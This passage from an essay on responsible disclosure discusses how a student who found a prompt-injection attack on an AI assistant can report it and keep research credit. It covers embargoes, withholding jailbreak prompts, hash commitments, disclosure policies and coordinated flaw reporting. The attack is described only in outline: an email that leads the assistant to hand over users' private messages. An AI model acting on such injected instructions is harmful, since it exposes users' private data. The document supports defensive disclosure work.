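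The drawback is that the company may block the attack, or the student's account, before the experiments are finished. The student can reduce this risk by running the tests that need the live assistant before sending the report. If those tests take three days, the report goes out on September 4 and a 30-day window ends on October 4 instead of October 1. The delay is worthwhile because the evidence may be impossible to collect later.

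The email also creates a dated record, though only the student and the company can see it. If a rival publishes in October, the student can show the email to a skeptical reader, but it doesn't count under conference rules on concurrent work. A student under pressure would probably still send it, because doing so takes almost no effort.

### Ask the conference for an embargo

An embargo keeps an accepted paper offline until a set date, which is August 11 for first-cycle papers at USENIX's 2027 symposium. An author submits the final version by January 14 and then has until February 11 to email the organizers and ask for an embargo. Asking in mid-January is safer, because the paper could already be online by February 11.

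Authors in the second cycle have until July 1 to request an embargo. USENIX publishes their papers on August 11 anyway, so an embargo seems to offer them little benefit.

An embargo protects the author's place at the conference. A rival who posts the same attack in March can't undo an acceptance from December, and the author can already list the paper in job applications. If the author reported the flaw when submitting the paper on August 25, 2026, the developer also has 351 days to respond.

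The USENIX embargo is too long for most flaws. It can delay publication by 209 days, and USENIX offers only one release date, so an author who needs another three weeks may have to wait seven months. If attackers have a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw each day, they have a 19% chance of finding it in that time. If rivals have a 0.5% chance of publishing it each day, there is a 65% chance that one of them will. USENIX allows preprints during review, but its call for papers doesn't cover preprints of embargoed papers, so an author who wants to post one before the embargo ends should ask USENIX first.

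An embargo makes sense if a developer is retraining a model and expects to finish in the spring, or if dozens of companies need time to respond. It doesn't help the student, because the first-cycle deadline passed a week before the student found the attack, and a second-cycle paper would stay offline until August even without an embargo.

### Publish the result and hold back the method

Authors can also publish what an attack achieves and keep the prompts or code private. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) did this in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, written for MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. They sent 264 dangerous requests to eight open-weight models, first directly and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. The table shows which material they published and which they kept private.

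| Material | Published | Held for authorized reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results | Each model's overall grade, and results by hazard and by attack category for all models combined | Each model's results by hazard and by attack category |
| Attacks | Broad categories | The specific attacks, the rewritten requests and the code |
| Automated judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | The models inside it, their prompts and its thresholds |

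Auditors and trusted researchers can examine the private material under controlled conditions, and a member organization has already reviewed the code for the attacks.

Maple and colleagues withheld the attacks because they could help people misuse models, and because developers could train on the prompts and score better without making their models safer. They assumed that nobody can take back a published result, and judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause. The team also held back each model's results by hazard until it can give margins of error. Those results are imprecise because the automated judge still makes more errors than the team considers acceptable, and there were only 24 original requests for each hazard.

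The findings are harder to check because ordinary readers don't have the prompts and responses. For example, three of the models gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, may have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. The judge may also have made mistakes. Someone with the prompts and responses could start ruling out some of these explanations. JailbreakBench, an earlier benchmark, instead requires submissions to include open attack material. This lets other researchers repeat the results, but it also lets developers train their models against the published attacks.

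MLCommons used known attacks, so it had no claim to priority to protect, but the student does. A preprint that says only that an email can make the assistant hand over private messages would publicly date the finding, but a rival who publishes the full method in October could fairly claim to have explained it first. The preprint would also show rivals and attackers where to look. Before relying on partial release, the student should give the draft to a colleague who doesn't know the attack. If the colleague can reconstruct the attack in a day, withholding the prompts offers very little protection.

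A student with a deadline would probably find this arrangement most tempting, because it puts a readable paper online in September. It is fair to the assistant's users only if the company has already had time to limit the damage and the colleague fails to rebuild the attack. After the student graduates, someone would also have to keep the private material and answer requests for it, which is easier for an organization like MLCommons than for one person.

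### Post a hash now and reveal the paper later

A cryptographic hash lets an author date a paper without showing it to anyone. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. There is no publicly known practical way to recover an unknown paper from its hash, or to make two files with the same hash.

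To commit to a paper m, the author picks a long random value r and publishes:

c = SHA-256(r ‖ m)

The symbol ‖ means that the paper directly follows the random value. The author later reveals r and m, so anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c.

Suppose the random value is "a" and the paper is "bc". Together they make "abc", whose hash begins ba7816bf. The author posts the full hash on September 25 and reveals "a" and "bc" on November 30. A reader computes the hash of "abc", gets the same hash, and knows that the author had the text by September 25.

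The random value prevents people from testing guesses. A rival who suspected that the paper's text was "bc" would have to try that guess with every possible random value. A single letter has only 26 possible values, so the random value should be much longer, such as 32 random bytes, which have 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The random value matters most if the author commits to a short claim, such as "the assistant leaks messages", since nobody is likely to guess a whole paper word for word. The author should also state the length of the random value in advance. Otherwise the author could later claim that the random value was "ab" and the paper was "c", which gives the same hash.

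The student could do this in a few minutes. They should post the hash to a public timestamping service or somewhere else they can't backdate it, because dates on a personal website or in a code repository are easy to fake. They must keep the file exactly as it was, since even correcting a typo changes the hash. It helps to include the assistant's recorded responses in the file, so that once the company has blocked the attack, the hash can show that the recordings existed before the fix.

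A hash proves only that somebody had the file by a certain date. It doesn't prove that the attack works or that no rival had it earlier. A dishonest author could post hashes of ten speculative papers and reveal only the one that turned out to be right, though this is harder if the file contains detailed results.

Reviewers don't have to treat the student as first, because priority is a reward for telling others what you found, and nobody can learn anything from a hash. If a rival publishes on October 10, the student's hash mainly shows that the student didn't copy. That could still persuade later authors to cite the two papers together.

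If the student posts the hash under a real name and prints it in a paper submitted for anonymous review, a reviewer can search for it and learn who wrote the paper. The student can avoid this by leaving the hash out of the paper until the final version.

Maple and colleagues mention timestamped submissions as another way to preserve researchers' credit. An organization that held the whole paper could confirm its contents before publication, which nobody can do from a hash. But the author would have to trust the organization to keep an unfixed flaw secret, and the January 2026 breach at ACM CCS is a reason to hesitate.

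### Write a policy before finding the flaw

Researchers who set their disclosure rules in advance don't have to work them out as a deadline approaches. A useful model is the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In the policy, last updated on August 27, 2026, Transluce treats security vulnerabilities differently from what it calls behavioral flaws.

Developers generally get advance notice of a new security vulnerability. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will normally wait no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible and widely regarded as undesirable, give attackers meaningful help in causing near-term harm, and have a feasible technical fix. A small number of severe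 jailbreaks qualify, such as those that work on many kinds of dangerous requests.

Most other problems with a model's behavior, including flattery, manipulation and hate speech, count as behavioral flaws. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about these before publishing. It considers whether the developer could and would fix the flaw in a reasonable time, and whether keeping it private would help or harm the public. This makes sense for a chatbot that flatters its users, since publicity helps people choose a better product and does little to help attackers.

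The requirement for a feasible fix is harder to defend. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so the student's attack might not count as a security vulnerability, even though it exposes private messages and the company could make the assistant ask before sending anything. A lab that copies the policy should give advance notice whenever the developer can do something to protect users.

Transluce also allows itself to withhold some attack prompts so that it can later test whether a fix works, and to give no notice to developers that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers or that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor. Withholding notice gives companies a reason to adopt such a policy, but until they do, their users may lose the benefit of advance notice.

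A non-disclosure agreement that Transluce signs to get special access to a model can also override the policy. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, tries to limit such restrictions. It asks companies that bring in outside evaluators to choose ones that keep full editorial control and to help those evaluators be open about their findings and the terms of their work.

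The forum also issues AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 makes evaluators publish and implement a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover. Developers then know what to expect, and outsiders can check whether an evaluator followed it.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest. One checklist question is whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor while doing the evaluation, so it misses people who have recently left or are discussing a job. In one assessment of Anthropic, the answer was "No" even though an evaluator was in talks about a job there. Someone who hopes to join a company may be inclined to give it extra time before publishing an attack. A limit like Transluce's 60 days leaves less room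 for favors, though Transluce can still agree to extend it.

A supervisor could write a one-page policy for the whole lab, and the student could link to it in the first email. The policy would mainly save the student an argument with the company over the date, and wouldn't help prove who found the attack first. If the lab has no policy on September 1, the student is unlikely to stop and write one.

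### Send one report to every affected company

A researcher working alone can't easily find every affected company or learn whether a rival has reported the same flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared infrastructure that could help with both problems.

Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, propose a standard flaw report that would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policies it violates, and include timestamps. For flaws in a model's output, they recommend stating how often the bad output appears. The proposal also includes legal language for safe harbors and a design for bounties on AI flaws.

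The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive these reports and pass them to everyone who could help, such as system developers, data suppliers and sites that host models. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* compares it to a public clearinghouse of known flaws. But the center would have to keep some reports private for a while, or attackers could use it as a list of unfixed flaws.

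Nobody seems to have built the full center, but in July 2026 a group that included Longpre released FLARE-AI, a working demo with some of its functions. A researcher can complete a report by answering six required questions, and the site suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling out forms for a dozen organizations could otherwise take a day or more. At launch, the site could deliver reports to only a few organizations. The team had tried prototypes with security researchers but had not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

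CERT/CC is one of the organizations connected to FLARE-AI. Its staff can review a report, contact other affected companies and issue a CVE number, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. A CVE number could give the student some credit even if a rival publishes first.

FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which makes it a less attractive target for attackers looking for unfixed flaws but means it can't later confirm when somebody filed a report. The organizations that receive a report should have dated copies. The student could also add a random value to the downloaded file and post a hash of the result.

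If only one company needed a warning, the student could email that company just as quickly. The system is more useful if other companies' assistants share the weakness, because a student three weeks from a deadline won't want to fill out a dozen forms. A working coordination center could also suggest a common publication date to teams that reported the same attack, even to different companies. But it would not know about a rival team that planned to publish without notifying anyone.
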